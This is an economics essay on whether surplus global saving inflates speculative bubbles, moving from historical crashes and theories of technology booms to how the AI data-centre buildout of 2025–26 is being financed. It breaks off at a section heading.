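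Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, gave the best-known explanation of these low rates. Summers (2013), in *IMF Fourteenth Annual Research Conference in Honor of Stanley Fischer*, revived the term "secular stagnation", which economists had used in the 1930s for a lasting shortage of demand. He was puzzled that even the housing boom had not overheated the American economy. He also compared the panic of 2008 to a power failure, after which factories should work overtime to catch up. But four years after the panic ended, the share of American adults in work had not recovered at all.

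Both puzzles would make sense if the natural short-term real rate had fallen to minus 2 or minus 3 percent by the middle of the 2000s. Central banks cannot cut their rates much below zero, so with low inflation they could not reach such a rate. Summers concluded that rules that make lending more expensive to prevent the next crisis would also weaken demand, which is already too low. His figure for the 2000s is hard to verify because it depends on how weak the economy would have been without the housing boom.

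NBER's *Secular Stagnation and the Decline in Real Interest Rates* (2019) summarises later estimates by Łukasz Rachel and Summers. They treat the rich countries as one economy and find that its natural real rate has fallen by about 3 percentage points since the 1970s, to around zero. Over the same period, government debt rose from about 20 to 70 percent of GDP, spending on pensions from 4 to 7 percent, and spending on health care for the old from 2 to 5 percent. These increases absorb or discourage private saving. They estimate that without them, the natural rate would have fallen by nearly 7 points. If interest rates had not fallen, desired saving in these countries would have exceeded investment by 9 to 14 percent of GDP.

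These estimates support the claim that saving was plentiful, but they place the surplus mainly within the rich countries. Those countries' combined current account balance has stayed within a range of less than 1.5 percent of GDP since the 1970s. In the years before 2019 it was rising, so there was a net outflow of capital from the group, which pushed its interest rates up.

So there was plenty of saving available to invest. Asset prices rose, and American households' wealth went from 6.2 times their income in 1999 to about 7 times in 2019. But there was no worldwide crash in the 2010s. American household debt fell from about 130 percent of disposable income in 2007 to about 100 percent in 2019, so there was no general credit boom to end in a crisis. There are three main candidates for the bubbles that excess capital would be expected to produce.

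**Chinese property** fits best. Chinese people saved a lot, the government restricted investment abroad, and families bought apartments as a store of wealth, much as Caballero's theory of asset shortages predicts. The debts of Chinese households and companies rose from a little over 110 percent of GDP in 2008 to about 200 percent a decade later. The government limited developers' borrowing in 2020. Evergrande, a developer that owed more than $300 billion, defaulted in 2021, and by 2024 yearly sales of new property had fallen by almost half. Banks then lent more to manufacturers, whose overbuilding has added to China's exports, so the renewal of the surplus fits too. However, the savings were Chinese, and low world interest rates had little effect. There was also no banking panic. Davis and colleagues would expect that in a country with a current account surplus, but state ownership of the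 banks probably mattered as much.

**Start-up funding** partly fits the excess-capital explanation. American venture capital investment grew from about $30 billion in 2010 to roughly $340 billion in 2021, then halved by 2023. Some of this was surplus saving. The Japanese company SoftBank raised nearly $100 billion for its first Vision Fund, of which Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund promised $45 billion and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala $15 billion. SoftBank and the Vision Fund put billions into WeWork, an office-rental company valued at $47 billion in 2019 that went bankrupt in 2023. But most of the growth in venture capital came in 2020 and 2021, when governments were sending out pandemic support and the ten-year real interest rate was about minus 1 percent. The one serious bank failure, Silicon Valley Bank's, came from rising rates. The bank had put start-ups' deposits into long-term government-backed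 bonds, which lost value when the Federal Reserve raised rates in 2022, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023.

Cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin pay no income, so they are the closest real equivalent to the worthless paper in Tirole's model. Their total value fell from about $3 trillion in November 2021 to less than $1 trillion a year later. Low interest rates may have helped inflate that apparent bubble, but bitcoin boomed again without them. It passed $100,000 for the first time in December 2024, when the ten-year real rate was close to 2 percent.

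The three candidates confirm that cheap capital can raise prices in speculative markets, but they are weak evidence that it causes crises. Nobody could have used the excess saving view to pick them in 2010. German property would have been as good a guess, and German house prices rose through the 2010s before falling in 2023 without a banking crisis. The view also fits too many outcomes, because excess saving can feed a bubble, be absorbed by government borrowing, or, as Summers said, leave the economy stagnating if there is no bubble. Testing the view would require predicting how much saving government debt can absorb and how large the remaining bubbles should be.

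### The three crashes link by link

The table rates the evidence for the claim's five links in each crash. "Supported" means that most of the evidence favors the link, "contested" that the evidence is mixed, and "absent" that the evidence is against the link. The fourth link is rated highly partly because these episodes are famous for their collapses.

| Link | Asia, 1997 | Dot-com and telecoms, 2000 | Housing, 2008 |
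|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Desired saving exceeds desired investment | Contested: Japan had a surplus, but there was little sign of a worldwide one | Contested: Asian surpluses grew, but so did American demand for capital | Supported: emerging-market surpluses more than doubled in 2004–06 |
| 2. Returns fall | Contested: low in Japan, high in the countries that borrowed | Absent: real rates were high at the peak | Supported: foreign buying held bond yields down, though they rose after 2004 |
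| 3. The surplus crowds into one market | Contested: European banks lent as much of the new money as Japanese ones | Contested: most foreign buyers were European, and Americans supplied much of the money | Contested: surplus countries bought safe bonds, while others financed the risky mortgages |
| 4. The market overbuilds or overprices, and collapses | Supported: clear in Thailand and South Korea, weak in Indonesia | Supported: both share prices and fibre networks | Supported: in several countries |
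| 5. The collapse renews the surplus | Supported: investment collapsed and borrowers became lenders | Supported: world investment and real rates fell | Contested: rates stayed low, but no single market took housing's place |

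## Whether booms in new technology follow a common pattern

Excess saving explains the dot-com boom less well than the housing boom, because real interest rates were high when technology shares peaked. Investment booms in canals, railways, electricity and radio also ended in crashes, long before Asian governments began to build up dollar reserves. Some economists have therefore looked for a cause in how new technologies spread.

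### Installation and deployment

In *Finance and technical change* (2004), the innovation economist Carlota Perez divides economic history since 1771 into five technological revolutions, each lasting about half a century. She traces the start of each one to the decline of the last. A mature industry still earns profits after it has saturated its markets and run out of cheap improvements, but it has few good uses for them. The money piles up with banks and investors, who can redirect it more easily than a company with factories, staff and suppliers can.

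Some of this money goes abroad as easy loans. British lenders financed canals in American states in the 1820s and 1830s, and Perez notes that every such wave of lending later led to a debt crisis. Some of it goes to inventors who could not have raised money a few years earlier. J. P. Morgan backed Edison in 1878, when electric power was just beginning, but at the height of his career he turned down Henry Ford because he thought cars were toys for the rich.

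Perez calls the next twenty or thirty years the installation period. A few early successes make their backers very rich, imitators follow, and soon investors have more money than there are projects to fund. They start buying shares to resell them, regardless of dividends. This helps pay for new infrastructure such as railways and power grids, which cost a great deal at the outset and earn little until they cover most of the country. Investors who plan to sell within months don't need to wait for those earnings.

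A crash and a recession end this period. Governments usually respond by restraining finance, and control of investment passes from financiers to the managers of the surviving companies. In the deployment period that follows, the technology spreads through the rest of the economy and growth is steadier, until the opportunities run out and idle money builds up again. Perez (2009), in *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble*, gives these dates:

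| Revolution and starting year | Bubble | Collapse | Deployment period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised industry and canals, 1771 | Canal mania | 1793 | Growth in Britain in the early 1800s |
| Steam and railways, 1829 | Railway mania | 1847 | Victorian boom |
| Steel and heavy engineering, 1875 | Several, in Argentina, Australia and elsewhere, financed mainly from London | 1890–93 | Belle Époque in Europe, Progressive Era in the United States |
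| Cars, oil and mass production, 1908 | The 1920s boom | 1929 | Boom after the Second World War |
| Computers and telecoms, 1971 | Internet boom, then the financial boom of the 2000s | 2000 and 2007–08 | Still an open question in 2009 |

Perez's account, like the excess saving view, begins with a surplus of capital, but the surplus comes from the profits of ageing industries instead of savings from abroad. In her account, the bubble forms two or three decades later, when the new technology is attracting money from everywhere, almost regardless of what it costs to borrow, so the original surplus is not what inflates it.

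### Two halves of one turning point

The last row of the table has two collapses, which Perez explains by distinguishing "opportunity pull" from "easy credit push". She attributes the internet boom to pull and puts the real interest rate at the time at 6 to 7 percent, which was high for the period since 1970. (This is roughly what banks charged borrowers, so it is higher than the bond yields quoted earlier.) She attributes the boom of the 2000s to push, as real rates were the lowest since the 1970s. Technology companies made up 40 to 60 percent of new stock market listings in the first boom and about 20 percent in the second, and the figures for financial companies were almost the reverse.

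Perez argues that the second boom happened because the first crash did too little damage. Most of the losses fell on Nasdaq shares, the recession was short, and the Federal Reserve cut interest rates. Scandals at companies such as Enron and WorldCom led Congress to tighten the rules for company management but not for finance. Asian exporters invested their surpluses in the United States, which fed a housing boom that had already begun. Financiers therefore stayed in control, and used computers and global networks to create and trade mortgage securities on a scale that was not possible before. She concludes that the two crashes together were equivalent to 1929.

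If Perez is right, foreign surpluses help explain the 2008 crash but not the 2000 one. She mentions the Asian crisis only in a footnote, as an event "of a different nature" whose quick resolution reassured investors. Her scheme therefore does not support the claim that all three crashes had the same cause.

The link between the two American bubbles is the weakest part of Perez's argument, since Ireland and Spain had larger housing booms without relying on complex mortgage securities. Her model is also hard to contradict, because it allows for one bubble, several bubbles in distant countries, or two in a row. In a later chart, she shows the recession between the installation and deployment periods lasting two years after the railway mania and fourteen years in the United States after 1929, and she gives no end date for the latest recession. Five revolutions are too few to establish a fifty-year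 cycle, and Perez presents the model as a tool for exploring history.

### Whether the opportunity or the credit comes first

*Anatomy of a Typical Crisis* (Kindleberger and Aliber, 2005) describes a model of booms and crises taken from the economist Hyman Minsky. In this model, a boom begins with a "displacement", an outside shock that improves the prospects for profit in at least one important part of the economy. Firms borrow to take advantage of it, banks grow more confident and lend more, and rising profits seem to justify the lending. People then start buying assets because they expect prices to rise. Experienced owners sell to newcomers, prices stop rising, and those who borrowed to buy have to sell. A bankruptcy or an exposed fraud may then turn the selling into a panic.

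Minsky sorted borrowers by whether their income covers their debt payments. Suppose a company owes $100 million at 8 percent interest and must repay $10 million of the loan this year, so it needs $18 million. With an income of $20 million it can pay all of this, which Minsky called hedge finance. With $12 million it can pay the interest but must borrow again to repay the $10 million, which he called speculative finance. With $5 million it must borrow even to pay the interest. He called this Ponzi finance, and many of the telecoms companies ended up in this group. A slowdown pushes borrowers from each group into the next, so a long boom leaves the economy more fragile even if nobody is dishonest.

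A boom in Minsky's model doesn't require an earlier surplus of saving, because banks create the credit as they become more optimistic. But the displacement, the shock that starts a boom, can itself be a surge of capital. Kindleberger and Aliber name cars, highways, electricity and telephones as the displacement in the United States in the 1920s, and information technology in the 1990s. For Asia in the 1990s, they name the collapse of Japanese asset prices and the rise of the yen, which sent money out of Tokyo, along with financial liberalisation in the countries that received it. In this model, the Asian boom began with capital being pushed out of Japan, while the dot-com boom began when a new technology attracted capital.

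In *The Bubble Triangle*, Quinn and Turner (2020) compare a bubble to a fire, which needs oxygen, fuel and heat. The oxygen is marketability, or how easily people can buy and sell the asset. The fuel is money and credit, and the heat is speculation. A fire also needs a spark, which for a bubble is either a new technology or a government policy that raises asset prices.

Excess saving would be part of the fuel for a bubble, because low returns push savers towards risk. Quinn and Turner cite the Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot, who joked that the English would rather put their savings into "a canal to Kamchatka" than accept a return of 2 percent. In their account, a surplus of capital can't cause a bubble in an asset that is hard to trade. They concede that judging whether the three conditions are present is partly subjective, which makes the framework easier to apply after a crash than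 before one.

### How prices can rise and fall without a mistake

Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, who had attributed Nasdaq prices to uncertainty about future profits, published a broader model of technological revolutions in 2009. In the model, the shares of innovative companies boom and bust even though investors are rational and there is no surplus of capital.

At first nobody knows how productive the new technology is, and only a few small companies use it. If it fails, the rest of the economy is hardly affected, so investors who own many different shares do not demand much extra return for the risk. Good results raise expected profits and share prices. If the results are good enough, the whole economy switches to the technology. A disappointment would then hurt everyone, and investors can no longer avoid the risk by spreading their money. They demand a higher return, which lowers the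 price they will pay for shares.

A simplified example, with dividends that stay constant once set, shows the effect. The price is the dividend divided by the required return.

| Stage | Yearly dividend | Required return | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few companies try the technology | $2 | 5% | $40 |
| The trials go well | $4 | 5% | $80 |
| The whole economy adopts it | $5 | 10% | $50 |

Adoption raises the dividend by a quarter, but the price falls by more than a third. Paying $80 beforehand could still have been reasonable. Suppose, for example, that there was a 10 percent chance that the economy would adopt the technology within a year and the price would fall to $50, and a 90 percent chance that it would not and the price would rise to about $83. The expected price is then $80, and the $4 dividend provides the required 5 percent return.

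In Pástor and Veronesi's model, historians who study only the technologies that changed the economy will repeatedly find a boom and a bust, although investors at the time could not have predicted the bust. The pair found support for the model's predictions in American railway shares between 1830 and 1861 and in internet shares between 1992 and 2005.

The model does not easily explain the size of some crashes. In the example, the required return has to double to produce a fall of 37.5 percent, while the Nasdaq fell 77 percent. Prices of fast-growing companies respond more strongly to a change in the required return, so the model could account for a larger fall than in the example. But it can't explain why 3Com's shares traded for less than the Palm shares their owners were about to receive.

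### Technologies that did not boom

Most histories of bubbles start with famous crashes and look for what they had in common, so they cannot show how often the same conditions did not lead to a crash. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch tried to avoid this problem by choosing technologies for their importance, whether or not investors had speculated on them. They used research on long economic cycles to select 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, and examined share prices and newspaper reports for each. They then tested their conclusions on 30 later technologies, including the internet and laparoscopic surgery.

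They found booms and busts in radio and, to a lesser degree, in television and the telephone, but none in insulin. Lasers and polyester also spread without one. Four conditions made a bubble more likely:

- Nobody knew how companies would make money from the innovation. In early radio, for example, department stores ran stations to attract customers, while the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) broadcast in order to sell radio sets.
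- Investors could buy shares in companies that depended almost entirely on the innovation.
- A simple, exciting story brought investors' expectations into line, often after a public event such as Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic in 1927.
- Many inexperienced people were buying shares.

The same technology can set off a boom in one market and not in another, as happened with arc lighting, the first commercial electric light. Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland in 1879, and the city's business elite financed his company through personal contacts. Few of them resold their shares early, and no bubble formed. In London, a company selling the same system set off a speculative boom in 1882. The London exchange listed small companies and let buyers wait up to two weeks to pay, so people could speculate with money they did not have. British electrical companies registered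 £9 million of authorised capital in five months before share prices fell sharply in May.

Goldfarb and Kirsch attribute the difference to how easily the public could trade, which Quinn and Turner would call marketability. Excess saving could also explain it, because Britain was exporting capital and the United States was importing it. Comparing one pair of cities can't distinguish between these explanations. The larger study can't either, because the cost of capital is not one of its four conditions. Its researchers also had to judge how exciting a story was when they already knew what had happened to prices. Some technologies that met their conditions did not have a bubble.

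In *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues studied 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 and detected a bubble in the parent companies' shares in 73 percent of cases. Their method requires share prices, so it excludes innovations developed only by private companies. The rate for all important technologies is therefore probably lower.

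Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, started with prices instead. They looked for every American industry since 1928 whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had also beaten the market by 100 percentage points. They found 40 such episodes. In 21 of them, prices then fell by at least 40 percent within two years. The chance of a crash rose with the size of the earlier gain over the market:

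| Gain over the market in two years | Chance of a crash in the next two years |
|---|---|
| 50 percentage points | 20% |
| 100 percentage points | 53% |
| 150 percentage points | 80% |

A sharp rise is therefore a warning, but investors cannot tell from it when to sell. Health stocks doubled between April 1976 and April 1978 and then rose by more than 65 percent a year for another three years. Even in the 21 episodes that ended in a crash, prices rose by an average of 30 percent after the doubling and peaked about six months later. Average returns after a doubling were close to those of the whole market, as Pástor and Veronesi would expect.

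Other features of the rise did help predict poor returns, which is harder to explain if investors are rational. Crashes were more likely when the rise was speeding up, share prices had become more volatile, companies were issuing many new shares, and new companies were outperforming old ones. Greenwood and colleagues found similar patterns in foreign markets between 1985 and 2014. The American sample has fewer than 40 independent episodes, though, because four of the 40 were parts of the dot-com boom and another four were parts of the 1929 boom.

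### Push and pull in three cases

**British railways in the 1840s** had both push and pull. Investors had recently lost money on loans to American states, several of which defaulted in 1841 and 1842. Good short-term bills in London paid only a little over 2 percent in 1843 and 1844, and in September 1844 the Bank of England cut its rate to 2.5 percent, its lowest up to then. The best railways were paying dividends of up to 10 percent. The money was mostly British, and buyers could put down about a tenth of a share's face value and pay the rest when the company asked for it. A buyer who had put down £2 on a £20 share made 50 percent if the price rose by £1.

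British railway shares roughly doubled between the start of 1843 and August 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. The Bank of England did not raise its rate until October 1845, after the peak. Construction went on for years because shareholders still owed instalments on their shares. Perez reports that in 1847 railways absorbed 7 percent of national income and nearly 55 percent of all British spending on buildings and equipment. Those payments strained the money market just as failed harvests forced Britain to import grain, and in October 1847 the government had to let the Bank exceed its legal limit on issuing notes. Some railway companies had also paid dividends out of new shareholders' money.

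The order of events fits the excess saving view well. Savers lost one outlet for their money abroad, returns fell, and they moved into the next market. But the same low rates applied to every other British industry, and savers chose railways because these were already profitable.

**The American boom of the 1920s** fits less well. The United States had surplus saving, which it lent abroad, and the Federal Reserve cut its rate to 3.5 percent in 1927. But it then raised the rate to 5 percent by mid-1928 and 6 percent in August 1929, while consumer prices were flat or falling. Loans to buy shares cost more than 7 percent on average in 1929, and most came from companies and wealthy individuals attracted by the high rate. Perez cites the economists Peter Rappoport and Eugene White, who regard investors' willingness to borrow at such rates as evidence that they expected extraordinary profits.

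Between 1926 and the 1929 peak, shares in high-technology companies rose by more than 200 percent, while the market as a whole rose 75 percent. An RCA share rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. After adjusting for dividends, it did not regain its peak until the 1960s. Low interest rates may have helped start the boom in 1927, but in its last and steepest stage, the returns investors expected from shares drew money in.

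Insulin reached patients in 1922, the same year that radio broadcasting took off in the United States. Capital cost drug makers about as much as it cost radio makers. But the University of Toronto held the insulin patent and licensed several manufacturers, and the main American one, Eli Lilly, did not sell shares to the public until 1952. Speculators therefore had no shares to buy, and no bubble formed. The drug still spread quickly and saved many lives.

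The comparison between insulin and radio is the clearest evidence that surplus capital isn't enough to cause a speculative boom. Surplus capital can make speculation more likely in a given year, but it can't explain why radio attracted speculators and insulin did not, when both were important inventions. Interest rates don't predict the outcome in the three cases either, since they were low before the railway mania and high in the last year of the 1920s boom.

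### What bubbles leave behind

Morck (2021) argues in *Kindleberger Cycles* that manias do some good because companies normally spend too little on innovation. He cites estimates that corporate research earns the company that pays for it 10 to 15 percent a year, while the economy as a whole gains 40 to 85 percent, because other firms learn from it. A mania funds projects that a careful company would reject. Electric grids survived the crash of 1929 and the internet survived the crash of 2000, though their investors lost heavily.

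The railway mania supports Morck's argument up to a point. Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway at the end of 1843 and more than 6,000 in 1850, and the network carried passengers and freight for generations. But his estimates are for research, so they don't cover a second line between the same two towns. Belgium's government planned and built the main lines of its network from 1834 without a comparable mania, so railways could be built without a bubble.

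Speculation can pay for a new network, but it can also discredit the technology, as it did in London's electrical boom. After share prices collapsed, Parliament passed a restrictive law with the support of gas companies, and British engineers lost years of practice. Goldfarb and Kirsch note that London remained dark well into the 1890s, when Paris and New York had electric light.

Whether a bubble does more good than harm also depends on whether its collapse brings down banks, as it did in 2008 but not after 2000. Not every bubble leaves something useful. Quinn and Turner point out that the Irish housing boom left half-built estates, and unwanted houses do little to help people invent things. Even useful infrastructure has to last until demand catches up, as railway embankments and telecoms fibre did.

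## Where the money for AI comes from

According to the excess saving view, AI is the latest outlet for capital that lacks better investments. If so, much of the money should come from savers outside the industry, those savers should be accepting low returns, and the surplus should have built up before the spending took off. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits only some of these predictions.

### What companies are spending

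Most of the spending comes from the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres. The main ones are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta and Oracle. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) put the capital expenditure of the five largest American technology firms, meaning their spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and networks, at $380 billion in 2025. They cite forecasts of roughly double that for 2026.

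Spending has since kept pace with those forecasts. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, found that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. He also tracked how their plans for the full year grew, in billions of dollars:

| | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
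| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | at least 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Total | at least 640 | 720–740 |

Some of this money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but the table omits Oracle and the Chinese companies. The research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

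The AI boom looked modest by historical standards until recently. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) estimate in *Financing the AI boom* that American spending on data centres and on factories for computer equipment had reached about 1 percent of GDP by mid-2025. That was about as large as the American shale oil boom and half as large as the rise in technology investment in the 1990s. Relative to GDP, Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s was more than five times as large as the AI boom.

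Projections for the next few years are much larger. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, calculates that building all the data centres announced or planned in the United States would cost about $8.2 trillion, an average of 2.8 percent of GDP a year until 2032. Spending on American railways was about 2.4 percent of GDP a year between 1865 and 1890, and spending in the telecoms boom was about 0.8 percent a year between 1996 and 2003. Developers will probably not finish everything they have planned, so 2.8 percent is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

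### From profits to borrowed money

The hyperscalers paid for the first years of the boom mostly out of their profits from advertising, software and cloud computing. Aldasoro and colleagues show that these companies had much less debt than other American firms. The telecoms companies of the 1990s, in contrast, borrowed most of what they spent.

Retained profits are a form of saving, so a supporter of the excess saving view could count them as surplus capital. But this surplus would resemble the idle profits of mature industries that Perez describes, which have little to do with foreign savers or the reserves of Asian governments.

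The BIS estimates that the five largest hyperscalers will spend more than $1 trillion over 2025 and 2026, which is more than their earnings and cash flow can support (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*). Some have issued bonds to cover the gap. Hyperscalers now issue 10 percent of the world's investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default, up from less than 1 percent in 2024 (Stan, 2026, *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*).

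Van Nieuwerburgh cites a 2025 estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley that hyperscalers need about $2.9 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2028, more than half of it from outside investors. Debt would make up about 40 percent of the $2.9 trillion. About $800 billion of that debt would come from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies and usually hold the loans until borrowers repay them. Another $200 billion or so would come from ordinary corporate bonds, and about $150 billion from securities backed by payments from data centres.

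Hyperscalers also rent data centres that other investors own. Meta's Hyperion project, a campus with a capacity of about 2 gigawatts and a cost of around $30 billion, shows how this works:

- Meta sold 80 percent of the project to Blue Owl, an investment firm, for about $2.5 billion.
- The company that now owns the campus borrowed $27 billion in October 2025, so debt covers about 90 percent of the cost.
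- Meta agreed to rent the campus for five successive periods of four years, starting in 2029. It can leave at the end of any period.
- If Meta leaves and the campus sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta must pay the difference.

Meta will almost certainly have to pay either the rent or the guarantee, but accounting rules let it leave both off its balance sheet for now. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that hyperscalers have promised about $970 billion in lease payments, $660 billion of which is not on their balance sheets.

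The Hyperion debt pays 6.58 percent, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. The difference adds over $5 billion of interest over the life of the loan. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts this because investors value it as a fast-growing software company, and heavy debts could lower that valuation. Since Meta is paying extra interest to make its debt less visible, it is evidently not building because money is cheap.

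Private credit fits the excess saving view better. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that private credit funds' loans to AI-related companies grew from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, nearly 8 percent of the funds' lending. Much of the funds' money comes from pension funds and insurers looking for higher returns than bonds offer. The funds charge AI companies 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charge other borrowers. Lenders therefore regard AI companies as about as risky as any other private borrower, while shareholders pay prices that only exceptional profits would justify. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders underestimate the risk or shareholders overestimate the profits.

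### Suppliers that finance their customers

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic spend heavily on computing but have no public credit ratings, so they cannot easily borrow on their own. Their suppliers help fund them instead. A cloud company or chip maker buys a stake in an AI developer, and the developer promises in return to buy computing or chips from it.

The IMF reviewed 14 of these "circular" deals made since 2023. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, report that the deals involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. Stan adds that the companies receiving the investment owe about $320 billion of that debt, and that a few of them account for most of the financing and promised revenue.

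In a hypothetical deal, a chip maker pays $10 billion for shares in an AI developer, which uses the money to buy $10 billion of chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of profit. Its cash has fallen by $3 billion, because in effect it has swapped chips that cost that much to make for shares that it values at $10 billion.

No outside saver had to provide $10 billion for this deal, so Borio and Disyatat's distinction between saving and financing applies to it. The large sums in circular deals are therefore weak evidence of a surplus of saving. The deal did require $3 billion worth of labour and materials, which the chip maker paid for with its own cash.

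The chip maker can do very well from the swap if the developer succeeds. If the developer fails, the shares become worthless and the $7 billion profit turns out to have been a $3 billion loss. The chip maker also loses a major customer. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk", because the investment loses its value just when the revenue it was meant to secure disappears. If the chip maker had borrowed to buy the shares, its lenders would be at risk too.

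Lucent took a similar risk in the telecoms boom, though the $8 billion it promised its customers is far less than the sums in the AI deals. Hyperscalers can absorb much larger losses than Lucent could because their other businesses are so profitable. The AI developers and the smaller companies that rent out computing power are more fragile. The BIS also warns that companies disclose little about the terms of these deals and may pledge the same asset to more than one lender.

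In April 2026 the IMF thought circular financing had a modest effect on financial stability. But by October it listed a fall in AI-related shares and debt as one of the three main risks to financial markets, alongside rising government bond yields and cyberattacks.

### Whether global imbalances are back

The case that surplus saving is behind the AI boom rests largely on one number. Blakeley writes that global "excess savings" will reach $1.95 trillion by the end of 2026, a third more than the increase in the three years before the 2008 crisis. She takes the figure from a Bloomberg article and credits it to IMF projections. ПРАЙМ's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of the same article, credits it to Bloomberg Economics. Both may be right, since Bloomberg's economists could have calculated it from the IMF's projections.

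According to ПРАЙМ, the figure is the cumulative rise in excess savings since 2023, not the amount that savers have spare in a single year. Blakeley describes it as cash waiting to be invested, but if the calculation uses current accounts, as the IMF's work on imbalances does, the surplus countries have already lent the money abroad.

The comparison with 2008 also depends on whether the rise is measured in dollars or relative to world output. World output in dollars is about twice what it was just before the crisis, so a rise that is a third larger in dollars is about a third smaller relative to output.

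The IMF's broader measure shows a similar pattern. It adds up every country's surplus or deficit, ignoring the sign, and divides the total by world GDP. Liang and Gallagher put this measure at 5.5 percent in 2006, 2.8 percent in 2019 and 3.7 percent in 2025. *The Persistence of Global Imbalances* (Chinn 2026) uses the IMF's October figures, in which the 2025 value is about 3.8 percent. Imbalances have therefore clearly widened since 2019, but they are well below their peak. The accumulated total of what countries owe one another, however, was about twice as high in 2025 as in 2006, at 53.8 percent of world GDP according to Liang and Gallagher.

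Surpluses have also become more concentrated. Capital Economics finds that China's surplus is larger relative to world output than before the 2008 crisis, while the American deficit has shrunk from 1.6 percent of world output in 2006 to 1.0 percent. China's surplus grew by about $300 billion in 2025, the largest increase by any country in the past twenty-five years, according to Allen and colleagues.

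Most of that Chinese surplus reflects a shortage of investment. Chinese saving has been high for decades, and Allen and colleagues attribute the increase in the surplus since 2023 mainly to falling investment. The decline began in property after the housing market turned down in 2022, and spread to manufacturing and infrastructure in the second half of 2025. They compare China to Japan in the 1990s, whose surplus was also available to finance a boom elsewhere.

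American borrowing goes mostly to the government. Since 2022 public saving in the United States has averaged about minus 0.8 percent of world GDP, compared with zero in 2000–06. Chinn cites estimates that when a rich country's budget deficit grows by 1 percent of GDP, its current account deficit grows by 0.35 to 0.40 percent of GDP. At that rate, the projected American budget deficit of 5.8 percent of GDP adds about 2 percent of GDP to the current account deficit, more than half of the total.

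AI explains part of the rest. Private investment was 18 percent of American GDP in the first three quarters of 2026, largely because of data centres and other AI capacity, according to Econbrowser's *EconoFact* (2026), Chinn's summary of his article. But the American deficit narrowed slightly in 2025, even though technology investment rose. Other investment fell and the government saved a little more, partly because of tariff revenue. In that year, at least, the United States did not need more net lending from abroad to pay for the AI boom.

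### How chip profits return to American markets

Blakeley argues that the excess savings are profits from the AI boom itself. When an American cloud company buys servers, part of the price goes to the Taiwanese company that makes the processors and the South Korean companies that make the memory chips. After paying their costs, these companies have more dollars than they can usefully spend on new factories. Blakeley quotes Bloomberg as saying that Samsung's free cash flow alone is almost a quarter the size of South Korea's foreign-exchange reserves.

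These profits appear in the national accounts as saving, and as a current account surplus. The chip makers can invest the money in American shares and bonds themselves, or pay it to shareholders, banks and pension funds that do so. Some of the cloud company's spending thus returns to American markets, where it can help pay for the next order.

Suppose American companies import $50 billion of chips, and the chipmakers and their shareholders put $30 billion of the proceeds into American securities. The chip purchases created this inflow of foreign capital, so it would stop if the companies stopped buying chips. This part of the surplus is therefore a result of the boom. It can prolong the boom and push up share prices, but it could not have started it.

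The timing supports this reading for South Korea. In its yearly assessments, the IMF judged the country's external balance to be moderately weaker than its economy warranted in 2023 and clearly stronger than warranted in 2025, after AI orders had surged. South Korea ran record trade surpluses in the first two months of 2026.

But Blakeley's explanation can't account for most of the surplus. Allen and colleagues report that in 2025 the current account surplus rose by $47 billion in Taiwan and $23 billion in South Korea. Together that is less than a quarter of China's $300 billion increase. Some of China's surplus comes from AI, because it exports electronics to data centre builders, but some comes from the collapse of its housing market, which has nothing to do with data centres.

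China's surplus could therefore be an independent cause of the boom, but the link is hard to trace. Governments led foreign buying of American securities in the 2000s, but private investors such as pension funds and hedge funds now do most of it, and they are more willing to take risks. ПРАЙМ reports that foreigners have bought a net $1.5 trillion of American shares since the start of 2024. About 20 percent of their American shareholdings are now in AI-related industries, up from 10 percent in 2019. Allen and colleagues also find that in 2025 capital inflows shifted towards shares and net purchases of Treasury bonds slowed.

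This fits the idea of foreign savers crowding into one market, and Frederic Neumann, HSBC's chief Asia economist, calls Asian capital the fuel of the American AI boom. However, most share purchases only transfer existing shares between owners, so they do not pay for data centres.

Foreign purchases can still help indirectly by raising share prices. Higher prices make it cheaper for AI developers to raise money by selling new shares, and they make American households feel richer. Allen and colleagues think this feeling is part of the reason households saved less in 2025. Lower saving leaves the country more dependent on foreign lending, as rising share prices did in the late 1990s. Regardless of how much saving is available, foreigners may also be buying simply because they expect AI companies to do well, as investors expected technology companies to do in 1999.

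### What interest rates show

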